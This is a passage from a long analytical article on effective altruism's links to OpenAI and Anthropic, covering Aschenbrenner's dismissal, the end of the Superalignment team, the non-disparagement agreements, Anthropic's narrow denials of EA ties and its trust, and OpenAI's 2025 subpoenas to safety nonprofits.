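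The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that the report also mentioned Aschenbrenner's ties to effective altruism, and added that nobody knew whether they had anything to do with his dismissal. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (Goldman, 2025) reported that he co-founded the EA chapter at Columbia University and then worked at the FTX Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's EA charity, on a small team that included William MacAskill. By 2025 he was engaged to another member of that team, Avital Balwit, who had become chief of staff to Dario Amodei at Anthropic. The engagement was reported in 2025, so it is not evidence of what OpenAI thought of him in 2024.

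In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner said that the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in all areas. He said he had shared it with three outside researchers for feedback, which he called normal practice at the company, after checking it for sensitive material and removing a reference to a future computing cluster. By his account, when he pressed OpenAI to say what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

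He also said that in 2023 he wrote an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign spies from stealing the company's models and research secrets. He showed it to colleagues and a few leaders, most of whom called it helpful. Some weeks later, he said, he sent it to members of the board because of a major security incident, and they pressed management about security. Management was angry, and the human resources department gave him a formal warning. He said that someone there told him it was racist to worry about spying by the Chinese Communist Party. He also said that when OpenAI fired him the next spring, it told him the memo was why this was "a firing and not a warning".

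The dismissal began with a conversation with a lawyer that soon became hostile. Aschenbrenner said the lawyer asked about his views on AI progress, the right level of security for AGI and whether the government should be involved. The lawyer also asked whether he and the Superalignment team were loyal to the company, and what he had been doing during the November crisis. OpenAI then spoke to some of his colleagues and searched his digital records, where it found the document. It also accused him of not being forthcoming, because he had not at first remembered who had received the document, and objected to his talking to outsiders about policy. One of its examples was a months-old private message to a colleague.

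OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment for Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. More than a week later, Zvi warned readers in *OpenAI #8* that only one side had spoken. OpenAI responded in July, in a New York Times report that also ran in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois said the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and "this did not lead to his separation". She added that the company disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

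OpenAI and Aschenbrenner may not have been talking about the same security incident. The New York Times linked his memo to a hacker who stole details from an internal discussion forum early in 2023. OpenAI told staff about the theft that April, but did not tell the public or the FBI. CryptoSlate quoted Bourgeois as saying that the company had dealt with this incident and informed the board before Aschenbrenner joined. But Aschenbrenner told Patel that the incident came a few weeks after he wrote the memo as an employee. Either there was a second incident or one of the accounts is wrong. The memo might settle the question, but it is not public.

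Aschenbrenner mostly concedes the facts behind OpenAI's disciplinary case. He sent an internal document to three outsiders when he already had a formal warning, and at first he could not say who had received the document. He admitted that he had "ruffled some feathers" over security and could have been more diplomatic. Former colleagues gave Goldman a similar account. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who worked at OpenAI at the time, admired how quickly Aschenbrenner took up a stalled project to label AI-written text, but a researcher still at the company found his bluntness with senior people alarming.

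The weak point in OpenAI's case is its claim that the information was secret. In mid-2023 the company publicly gave its Superalignment team four years to solve the problem of controlling superintelligent AI, which pointed to 2027. Shapira's *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead* described the target at the time. If the line about AGI was really the most sensitive part of the document, dismissal was a harsh penalty, but the only description of the document comes from the dismissed employee.

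The two accounts of the memo are also less contradictory than they sound. OpenAI could have treated the document as the offence and the earlier warning as a reason for a heavier penalty, and then said truthfully enough that it had not fired Aschenbrenner for his security concerns. An employee in his position would still have concluded that going to the board had led to the dismissal.

The lawyer's questions are the best evidence that OpenAI suspected Aschenbrenner of divided loyalty. Bourgeois's published replies neither confirmed nor denied that the lawyer had asked them. Aschenbrenner's account was not under oath, and he gave it while launching a hedge fund and a long essay on AI that benefited from the publicity. But he had turned down nearly $1 million in equity to keep the right to speak, which makes his account somewhat more credible. He told the Times that the dismissal was politically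 motivated.

Even if Aschenbrenner's account is entirely accurate, the questions he listed were about the November crisis and the Superalignment team, and he did not mention any about EA. The team's co-leader had voted to dismiss Altman, and Aschenbrenner had refused to sign the staff letter calling for Altman's return, despite what he described as pressure to do so. According to The Mendocino Voice, McCauley later testified that directors heard reports during the crisis that Altman and Greg Brockman were telephoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Managers who saw the crisis as a coup would have had reason to ask about loyalty even if they were not thinking about EA. Someone who believed that effective altruists had organised a coup might have asked the same questions, but there is no testimony that anyone at OpenAI asked them for that reason.

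His later career also makes him a poor example of an agent of the movement. His essay, *Situational Awareness*, urged the United States to take the race with China seriously, and his fund, which invests in companies likely to profit from AI, held more than $1.5 billion by October 2025. A former OpenAI governance researcher told Goldman that some people who worry most about AI risk now dislike him and "basically think he sold out". This is little evidence of what OpenAI's managers believed in 2024, but it shows that an EA background can be a poor guide to what someone will later argue for.

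Much less is known about Izmailov, who later went to work at Anthropic. He had no reported EA ties, and the public evidence for the alleged leak is a single anonymous source. The company accused both men of leaking, so his lack of reported ties weakens the idea that EA was the common reason for the two dismissals, though it could still have had a different reason for each.

### The end of the Superalignment team

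Sutskever and his co-leader, Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, within hours of each other. Others concerned with safety had already gone. Fortune (2024) listed Aschenbrenner, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, and asked whether the company was gradually depleting its safety staff. OpenAI then dissolved the Superalignment team and moved its researchers into the main research organisation.

Leike explained his departure in a series of posts. He said that OpenAI had given the team too little say in the company's work and too few resources, and that disagreements over this had reached a "breaking point", as Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information reported. He wrote that safety culture had taken second place to "shiny products". Altman thanked him and agreed that OpenAI had more to do on safety, but gave no details.

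The main resource in dispute was computing power. Safety researchers need it to train and test models, and they compete for it with product teams. When OpenAI launched the Superalignment team, it promised the team 20% of the company's computing power. Aschenbrenner said the promise had helped to recruit people and that OpenAI then failed to keep it. He thought people could reasonably disagree about how much the team needed. He was angry that the company had made the promise because something more urgent than long-term research would always come up, and had then put more urgent work first anyway. He did not say how much computing power the team got.

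Leike's explanation suggests that he left by choice because the company had put commercial work first. OpenAI's finances make that reason plausible. By October 2024 it had raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, and Fortune (2024) described its profit-making side as steadily gaining on its original purpose. Leike moved to Anthropic, as did OpenAI co-founder John Schulman later that year. Sutskever founded his own company to work on safe AI. He also had a more personal reason to leave, because he had helped remove a chief executive who was now back in charge.

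OpenAI dissolved the team because it preferred to have safety researchers working inside the wider research group. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes thought this defensible because it would keep the researchers from being isolated, but he also thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. Product managers may find a separate team easy to ignore, but its leaders can at least complain publicly, as Leike did, when the company gives it too few resources.

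None of these accounts mentions hostility to effective altruism as a cause, and the pattern of departures cannot establish it either. Karen Hao writes in *Empire of AI* (2025), the book that contains *Gods and Demons*, that many members of OpenAI's "Safety clan" were early adherents of the movement. If so, any decision that drove out safety researchers would also have driven out effective altruists, whether or not anybody at the company cared about EA. Separating the two explanations would require comparing safety staff who had EA ties with those who did not, and nobody has published such a comparison.

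In July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, the head of its Preparedness team, to another research role. The team tested models for catastrophic risks before release, so Mądry held one of the most important safety posts left in the company. He was a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*, a former ally of Altman. No report tied him to effective altruism. His reassignment suggests that safety leaders could lose their posts without having opposed Altman or belonged to the movement, but it is only one case, and a move within a company is milder than a dismissal.

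By August 2024 the departures had become part of a wider argument about EA. Fortune (2024), reporting on the exodus of AGI safety researchers, quoted Kokotajlo and described the views of critics who think AGI is decades away. They complained that organisations with EA ties funded much of the research on extinction risk, and that the resulting laws would punish developers and stifle useful work. Their example was SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful models, which groups with EA ties supported and OpenAI opposed. Kokotajlo was disappointed but not surprised by OpenAI's opposition. The article is evidence that people outside the company were suspicious of EA that summer, but it doesn't explain why Leike had too few chips in the spring.

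### The exit agreements

OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement that barred them from criticising the company, and the paperwork threatened their vested equity (shares they had already earned) if they refused. Their public statements may therefore leave out criticism. Kokotajlo refused to sign. Fortune reported in May 2024 that he said he had given up his equity so that he could speak freely.

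Altman acknowledged that the provision existed. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign, but that the threat should never have appeared in any document. He said he had not known about it and called this "one of the few times I've been genuinely embarrassed running OpenAI". His statement is strong evidence that the terms were real, since he had an incentive to deny them if he could, but much weaker evidence that he didn't know about them, since admitting that he did would have hurt him.

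Aschenbrenner also refused to sign, but he had not yet earned his equity. OpenAI fired him just before his first shares were due to vest and offered him the equity if he signed. He accepted that such conditions might be fairer in a severance deal, where the money is extra, than when a company attaches them to shares an employee already owns.

OpenAI had ordinary commercial reasons for the agreements. Many companies pay departing staff to keep quiet, and OpenAI had investors to reassure and rivals eager to hire its people. Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner and Altman gave no indication in their accounts that OpenAI wrote the terms with effective altruists in mind. But the terms most affected people who wanted to criticise the company, and in 2024 many of those were safety researchers. Kokotajlo left voluntarily, but he was then forced to choose between his shares and his freedom to explain himself.

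The agreements also skewed the public record of early 2024. Patel suggested to Aschenbrenner that a former employee who had signed could not have given an interview like his, and Aschenbrenner thought that was probably right. The fullest accounts therefore come from people who were angry or principled enough to give up a lot of money, and anyone who left quietly because managers distrusted their EA connections may have been unable to say so. In June 2024 a group of current and former OpenAI employees asked AI companies for stronger whistleblower protections and said many of them feared retaliation for raising concerns.

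## What Anthropic has said about its ties to effective altruism

Anthropic, which Jan Leike and John Schulman joined after leaving OpenAI, has closer links to EA donors than any other leading lab. It could not dismiss questions about the movement as OpenAI had before the November 2023 crisis, because the identities of its funders, its president's husband and the members of the trust that helps choose its board were public. Its leaders have discussed the subject rarely and briefly. They have declined the label for themselves and played down EA's importance in the company. Some of the sharpest complaints about this have come from effective altruists.

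### Statements from 2024 to 2026

Anthropic's leaders usually emphasize caution when they explain the company. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for Time magazine, opens in the summer of 2022, when the company had about 50 staff and had just finished training the first version of its chatbot, Claude. Dario Amodei knew that releasing it could bring fame and money, but he worried about the consequences.

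Amodei told the rest of that story early in 2025 in *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a public interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US foreign-policy think tank. He said Anthropic held Claude back for roughly six months, partly because it did not want to start a race, and so arguably missed the chance to launch before ChatGPT. He gave his usual reason for leaving OpenAI, that its leaders were not serious enough about building AI carefully. An effective altruist could have given the same reason, as could anyone else who thought AI was dangerous. Neither he nor anyone in the audience brought up effective altruism.

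By then Anthropic had hired Holden Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband, without announcing it. Mathews and Goldman (2025) broke the news on 13 February in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*, after Karnofsky updated his LinkedIn profile. A spokesperson confirmed that he had joined in January as a "member of the technical staff" and was working on safety planning.

The best-known statements appeared in Wired in March 2025. Asked about effective altruism, Daniela Amodei said she was "not the expert" on it, did not "identify with that terminology" and had the impression that it was "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early employee who helps write the principles Anthropic uses to train Claude, said she had "definitely" met effective altruists at the company, "but it's not a theme of the organization or anything". Alongside these remarks, Wired reported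 some facts that complicate them, including Karnofsky's job and Askell's former marriage to William MacAskill.

Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that Dario Amodei has insisted in press interviews, including one with Vanity Fair, that he is not a member of the effective altruism movement. They wrote in September 2026, just after a memo circulating in the White House had described him as one of the movement's builders.

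Journalists have sometimes overstated this denial. The news agency AFP wrote in November 2026 that he "now distances himself from the movement", but the photo caption in eNCA's version of the report, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), describes him as denying "any link". Given his record, such a denial would be false. Curi and Caputo attribute to him only a denial of membership, which is much harder to disprove because the movement has no membership list.

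In October 2026, Anthropic published a much longer account of itself in its S-1, the prospectus a US company must file before first selling shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risks in the roughly 300-page filing. Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people at the company share this concern. It also listed Dario Amodei's reputation as a risk to the business.

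The company therefore put the belief that outsiders most often associate with EA into a legal document. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, still thought the company had played down the danger to "sound as much as possible like a normal company". None of his ten main takeaways from the filing concerns effective altruism. This is weak evidence that such a long filing contains no direct statement about the movement, but one would probably have attracted comment so soon after the White House memo.

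### Giving, family and work

Dario Amodei's oldest documented tie to effective altruism is through charitable giving. He was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, and he wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog. Daniela Amodei said on a podcast that he was a fan of GiveWell by about 2007 or 2008, before effective altruism had a name. Taking the pledge is a common way to join the movement, and by that test he belonged to it in its earliest years.

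Amodei's pledge to give away a tenth of his income is poor evidence of what he thinks now. At least one other early signatory has since publicly rejected effective altruism, and the pledge doesn't commit anyone to a view about AI. Amodei's time as an adviser to Open Philanthropy is more recent and closer to his work. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, also advised it in that period and lived in the same house as Amodei and Karnofsky.

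Daniela Amodei's main tie to effective altruism is her marriage. Her husband had run the movement's largest funder, so she could hardly have avoided learning about EA. The couple's wedding website, from October 2017, described them both as "excited about effective altruism" and defined it in one line. She may have changed her mind in the following seven years, as many people did after FTX collapsed, but she did not tell Wired that she had.

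Karnofsky's job at Anthropic matters more here than his marriage. According to Mathews and Goldman, he works on the company's responsible scaling policy, which sets the safeguards it must have in place as its models become more dangerous, and he reports to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer. He had earlier pressed OpenAI on safety as a member of its board. Someone who suspects the effective altruism movement of steering AI companies could cite him as their best example, though Anthropic confirmed his hiring when asked, and he has a manager who can overrule him.

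His appointment also raises a concern unrelated to effective altruism. It meant that three close relatives held influential posts at one company, and colleagues might not feel free to criticise the safety policy of the president's husband.

Askell was the 67th person to sign the pledge, and her personal website still mentioned it in 2025. She wrote her doctoral thesis on how ethics should deal with infinite quantities, a problem that interests many longtermists. She has not hidden any of this, and her remark to Wired was about Anthropic, not herself.

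Critics also count shared beliefs as ties to effective altruism. They point to the company's first stated value, to "maximize positive outcomes for humanity in the long run", and to its decision to employ a researcher on model welfare, the question of whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. Few people outside EA circles had taken up that question. When an audience member at the Council on Foreign Relations asked about the appointment, Amodei said he took the "functionalist" view that whether a system has experiences depends on what it does, not what it is made of. He said that if models come to behave as people do, their makers should at least consider the possibility that the models have experiences. He thought one practical step might be a button marked "I quit this job", which a model could press if it disliked a task.

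He admitted that this would make him sound "completely insane". Conversations with effective altruists may well have influenced his answer, but functionalism is a long-established position in the philosophy of mind. The welfare researcher and the stated value add little to the evidence from the pledge, the shared house and the marriage.

### Investors and the founders' wealth

Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the three EA donors who backed Anthropic in its first two years, no longer has a stake. His exchange, FTX, invested $500 million. After FTX collapsed, its administrators sold the holding in 2024 for $884 million, which went towards repaying customers. By the time Anthropic listed its shares, its largest private investors reportedly included Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Shultz, 2026, *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*).

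The founders' money may now matter more to effective altruism than the early donors' money matters to Anthropic. KQED, the San Francisco broadcaster, reports in *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* that the seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, and that the company has pledged 5% of its shares. When effective altruists discussed the founders' promise in early 2025, they knew of it mainly from a passing remark in a recorded conversation between the co-founders. By October 2026, Fortune was reporting that the seven were splitting about $200 billion almost evenly. Eighty per cent of that is about $160 billion, and EA donors spent a tiny fraction of that amount on AI safety research in 2021 and 2022.

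These are paper values, and the founders could take decades to give the money away. The promise also doesn't show that they are effective altruists, since plenty of billionaires with no connection to the movement have pledged most of their fortunes to charity. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, a long attack on the movement, predicts that billions will flow to EA because Anthropic "is basically an EA organization", but that is the point in dispute. The recipients would be better evidence than the promise. Large gifts to AI safety groups and GiveWell's recommended charities would support Torres, while gifts to universities and hospitals would not.

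### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. Its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The founders added a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust because a future board might give up that purpose under commercial pressure. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the trustees hold a special class of shares, Class T, which lets them elect a growing number of directors.

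In March 2025 the trust had three members, and all of them had some connection with effective altruism or its donors:

| Trustee | Position | Kind of tie |
|---|---|---|
| Zach Robinson | Chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism | Ran an EA organisation |
| Neil Buddy Shah | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; former managing director of GiveWell | Had worked for an EA-linked organisation and spoken at EA conferences |
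| Kanika Bahl | Chief executive of the charity Evidence Action | Ran a charity that GiveWell had long supported |

Robinson's tie is extremely strong, but Bahl's is debatable. Someone defending Anthropic pointed out that she had worked in global health before effective altruism existed, and that taking Catholic donors' money does not make a charity Catholic. The same person accepted that the link was closer than they had first thought, because Open Philanthropy had been Evidence Action's main funder for many years. Shah and Bahl also came from the part of the movement that fights disease and poverty, so their careers are weak evidence of their views on AI.

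The trust has since added people with different backgrounds. In 2026 Anthropic announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Daniela Amodei welcomed his knowledge of how economies react to disruption. The company described the trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI".

The directors the trust has chosen are better evidence of how it has used its power. They include Jay Kreps, who ran the data software company Confluent; Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; and Vas Narasimhan, who heads the drug company Novartis. When Narasimhan joined in April 2026, Anthropic said that trust-appointed directors now made up a majority of the board. These directors look much like the ones OpenAI recruited after its crisis, and they would be odd choices if the EA-linked trustees had wanted to put effective altruists in charge of the company.

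The trust also has less power than its right to elect directors suggests. On Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, the founders will largely run Anthropic through a special share of their own, and they and the employees can together overrule the trustees. The trust would take control only after enough founders had left. He concluded that it looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' connections therefore matter less than they first appear to, and the founders' connections matter more.

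### The argument over the Wired remarks

The Wired interview angered effective altruists more than anyone else. In March 2025 a contributor to the movement's main forum accused Anthropic of lacking candour, deliberately echoing the OpenAI board's complaint about Altman. The post listed most of the ties described above. The contributor argued that a reader who knew nothing about Anthropic would take Askell to mean that it was like Google, where you might happen to meet an effective altruist in the cafeteria. Such a reader would not guess that many of the staff had joined for EA reasons or that all three trustees had EA ties.

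The contributor asked only that Anthropic and the Amodeis acknowledge how many people at the company acted on the movement's principles, not that they adopt the EA label. In the contributor's view, the remarks were also a bad sign, because if Anthropic's leaders would shade the truth about something so easy to check, people had less reason to trust them on harder questions where more was at stake.

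Eighty-eight comments followed. The main defence was that the Amodeis had declined only a social identity. On this view, a person can want to do as much good as possible, sign a pledge and live with effective altruists without regarding themselves as part of the movement. The defender added that Dario Amodei's pledge, guest post and shared house were more than ten years old. That is wrong about the house, which he still shared with Karnofsky in 2017, eight years before the interview. The defence is otherwise sound on the question of identity, since nobody in the discussion produced a statement in which either Amodei called themselves an effective altruist. But critics were more concerned with how much the answers left out.

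Several people blamed the setting for the disputed remarks. The remarks totalled 44 words, chosen by the article's writer, who had already told readers that many early investors had EA links. An Anthropic employee who identified as an effective altruist called it an "incredibly tricky situation" when a journalist is looking for the most damaging things a person has ever said. The employee said the quotations were misleading when read alone, but also that they would not have made the remarks themselves. That concession is significant because the employee liked the company and had good reason to defend it.

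That employee also gave the best available description of the staff, saying that they knew many colleagues who were effective altruists, and that Anthropic was far more influenced by EA than almost any other large company but far less than an EA organisation. Nobody offered a figure, and the defender who thought Askell's remark fair did not know what share of employees considered themselves part of the movement. The share has probably fallen since 2022, when Anthropic had about 50 people, because the company has hired so many more. A claim that only a few of today's staff are effective altruists could therefore be true, but it is a guess.

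Daniela Amodei's claim that she was not an expert on effective altruism drew the most criticism. One commenter found it hard to read as anything but a lie and quoted her wedding website. Others objected that smart people are not automatically experts in their spouses' fields, and that using a couple's wedding page against them was a low blow. The objection about expertise has some merit, since almost anyone would be a beginner next to Karnofsky. But she was running one of the world's most powerful AI companies and speaking to a reporter about effective altruism, so it seems fair to compare her answer with something she and her husband had published.

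Her description of the term as "outdated" is harder to defend now than in 2025, when the movement was still recovering from FTX. In November 2026 Robinson told AFP, "We're on an up right now," citing attendance at a conference in New York the month before. He saw the scrutiny as a chance to explain the movement better, because "people are curious to learn about us now". He also wanted to correct the assumption that EA is mainly about AI, and said that global health and development had for many years received much more of its money.

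### Why distance suits both sides

Some effective altruists wanted more distance from Anthropic. They disliked Dario Amodei's talk of racing China and the company's part in advancing the technology, and one proposed that the movement bar the company from its conferences and that 80,000 Hours stop advertising Anthropic's jobs. The Anthropic employee noted that much of the strongest opposition to the company comes from people associated with EA, which suggests that an association with the movement would not bring it reliable allies.

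The movement also has a financial reason to keep its distance from Anthropic. One contributor guessed in 2025 that the Anthropic shares held by people sympathetic to EA might be worth $5 billion to $30 billion or more. Another pointed out that this creates a conflict of interest. If effective altruists expect Anthropic's wealth to pay for their work, they have a motive to go easy on Anthropic, be harsh about OpenAI and favour laws that suit the company. Outsiders could reasonably discount their advice even if none of them had been influenced. The argument is much stronger now that the founders hold about $200 billion.

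But keeping quiet about the relationship makes that conflict harder for outsiders to see without reducing it. One contributor suggested a firewall between donors with Anthropic shares and the people who decide on grants, which would work just as well if everyone involved spoke openly.

One commenter also argued for distance on commercial grounds, saying that companies usually harm both themselves and the cause when they declare loyalty to anything but the blandest social goals. This commenter thought Daniela Amodei should have been clear about her own relationship with EA and then changed the subject. Another was surprised that anyone expected the president of a company worth about $61.5 billion to avoid corporate language, but did not think her position excused it.

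### What Anthropic's leaders denied

Taken literally, most of the statements hold up. They mislead through what a reader would naturally infer from them.

| Statement | Literal denial | Likely inference | Evidence on the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniela Amodei: "I'm not the expert" | Expertise in EA | She knows little about it | Weak: she was publicly enthusiastic in 2017 and is married to one of its leading figures |
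| Daniela Amodei: "I don't identify with that terminology" | Using the label | She has little to do with the movement | Mixed: strong family ties, no known use of the label |
| Askell: "not a theme of the organization" | That EA defines the company | Effective altruists are rare there | Doubtful: an employee knew many, but nobody has published a count |
| Dario Amodei: not a member | Membership | He has no ties to the movement | Wrong: he took its pledge and advised its largest funder |

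Only the remark about expertise comes close to being false, and whether it is depends on what counts as an expert. The other three statements are accurate answers to narrow questions, but critics argue that Anthropic's leaders knew readers would take them as answers to broader ones. Nobody has published an internal message or instruction showing that the company agreed on this approach, although Curi and Caputo write that Anthropic "has been working to distance itself" from EA. One interview could be a slip, but Daniela Amodei's remark, her brother's repeated denials of membership and the silence about Karnofsky's hiring make a deliberate policy more likely. Still, three people who were each tired of the question might have behaved in much the same way.

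Candour matters here partly because Anthropic has asked people to judge it by a high standard. In her foreword to the *2026 Public Benefit Report*, Daniela Amodei wrote that she would not expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith" and that "we owe the public an honest accounting of our work". She was writing about safety and the benefits of AI, but any honest account of a company's work includes why its leaders and trustees do it, especially when the company asks the public to rely on their motives.

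The narrow denials have not persuaded hostile readers. Shultz divides Anthropic's newly rich staff into open effective altruists, people who are "hiding in plain sight" and people who are at least curious about the movement. Shultz has no category for employees who aren't effective altruists, so a denial becomes a reason for suspicion. This is unfair to anyone who really has left the movement or never joined it. But Anthropic's leaders made the suspicion easier to believe by giving answers that readers could check within minutes against a pledge list and a wedding website.

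A fuller answer would also have had a drawback. If Daniela Amodei had told Wired that many of her colleagues were motivated by EA ideas, the company's opponents would have quoted her in later attacks. Even without such a quote, the White House memo made a case against Anthropic under the heading "The Anthropic knot", based largely on family and career ties that were already public.

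## Accusations in 2025 that safety advocates are a funded network

After the November 2023 crisis, critics of effective altruism (EA) mostly looked for its influence inside the labs. In 2025 they turned to the small non-profits that lobby for AI regulation and asked who funded them. Two accusations drew attention in the same week of October 2025. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, questioned the funding of groups that had criticised the company, and David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of spreading fear for its own advantage. Zeff (2025) reported in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that both men suggested some safety advocates were serving themselves or billionaires behind the scenes. Kwon meant Elon Musk, but when Sacks named donors, he named people linked to EA.

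### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Musk's lawsuit gave OpenAI a legal way to investigate its critics. Either side in an American lawsuit can send subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents, to people outside the case. OpenAI (2025) countersued Musk in April 2025, accusing him of continued attacks and a "fake takeover bid". It was also trying to give its business a more conventional for-profit structure, which Musk and several non-profits opposed.

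One of those non-profits was Encode, an AI policy group with three full-time employees. It had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments and worked on SB 53, a California bill that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena to the home of its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as he and his wife sat down to dinner, and Encode also received one. Calvin kept quiet until the governor had signed the bill, then described what had happened on X on 10 October, according to Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*.

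Tyler Johnston, founder of a watchdog group called the Midas Project, had a similar experience. The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* describes two 15-page subpoenas, one for the group and one for Johnston personally. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* adds that several other small groups faced subpoenas or complaints, including CANI, a coalition opposed to the restructuring. OpenAI suspected a link to Musk because CANI's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The owners, an elderly couple, explained that the street used to be called Tesla Street.

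Kwon published the list of documents that OpenAI had demanded from Encode. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, reproduced all nine requests in a hostile commentary. Six concerned Musk or the takeover bid. OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk had helped to found Encode, given it money or coordinated its campaigning. Two of the six also covered Meta, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, and the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 pause letter. The other three went much further:

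- the name of every Encode funder, with the amount and date of each contribution;
- all documents about OpenAI's governance and any change to it;
- all documents about SB 53 or its possible effect on OpenAI.

Kwon said it was odd for a safety group to side with Musk, and that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. He thought this "raises legitimate questions about what is going on". OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest. Kwon called subpoenas a routine part of litigation and said lawyers commonly ask for "all" documents and then negotiate. He also said the process server had phoned Calvin to arrange a time.

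This explanation fits the requests about Musk fairly well, since Encode had entered the lawsuit on his side and OpenAI could reasonably ask whether he was funding the group. It doesn't explain the requests about SB 53 well, because the bill had nothing to do with the case and was still under debate when the subpoena arrived. Kwon himself weakened the explanation by saying that OpenAI had long been asking who funded Encode's work on both the lawsuit and the bill. He denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53. But the company had urged the governor to treat developers as compliant if they had already signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined certain international frameworks, and Calvin thought this might have exempted OpenAI from the bill's main requirements.

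The explanation is even weaker for the Midas Project, which had taken no part in the lawsuit. Kwon answered that the group had campaigned in support of Musk's opposition to the restructuring. Johnston said that if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". He said OpenAI instead demanded a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the company.

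Encode said that Musk did not fund it and had never spoken to it. It refused to hand over private communications, and Calvin said OpenAI never replied to Encode's formal objection. He believed OpenAI had used the Musk lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics and suggest that Musk was behind them all. He also said that a magistrate judge had criticised how OpenAI gathered evidence for the case.

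Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, objected on X the same day. Writing in a personal capacity and at "possibly a risk to my whole career", he said that "this doesn't seem great". He agreed with his employer that Musk was "certainly out to get us", but thought OpenAI could fight him with what was already public and engage constructively on SB 53. He warned the company against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". His objection carries more weight than those of OpenAI's usual critics because he shared Kwon's view of Musk and risked his job by objecting. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, also condemned OpenAI's "dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in policy work, while praising some of its safety research.

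### Whether OpenAI suspected Musk or EA donors

The documents suggest that OpenAI's suspicions centered on Musk. None of the nine requests names effective altruism, Open Philanthropy or Dustin Moskovitz, its main donor. OpenAI kept pursuing Musk after the subpoenas. In April 2026 Kwon asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate him for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). OpenAI also alleges on its website that Musk and his intermediaries ran a smear campaign and that he coordinated with Zuckerberg.

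Some circumstantial evidence suggests that OpenAI's suspicion extended beyond Musk. A complete list of funders would have revealed any EA donors as well as Musk. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, told the San Francisco Standard that the company wanted to know whether the groups' backers held "direct equity stakes in competitors". That describes Musk, who owns a rival AI company, but also Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who were early investors in Anthropic. Nine days before Calvin told his story, OpenAI's lawyers had asked Sutskever about Toner's links to Open Philanthropy. So OpenAI had effective altruism in mind that autumn, but nothing public shows that this was the reason for the subpoenas.

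The subpoenas also alarmed people outside AI safety. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* lists them among the things that unsettled non-profit and foundation leaders during the restructuring.

### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

Sacks's dispute with Anthropic began with an essay that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who leads its policy work, published on 13 October 2025. The essay, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", argued that too many people were pretending AI could not threaten humanity. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that Sacks also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup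 ecosystem".

Regulatory capture usually means that an industry controls the officials who are supposed to regulate it. Sacks used the term for a related tactic, in which a large company frightens the public into supporting rules that its smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. The immediate dispute was over state laws. The White House had supported a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and Anthropic had opposed the ban as too blunt. After the ban failed, Anthropic endorsed SB 53.

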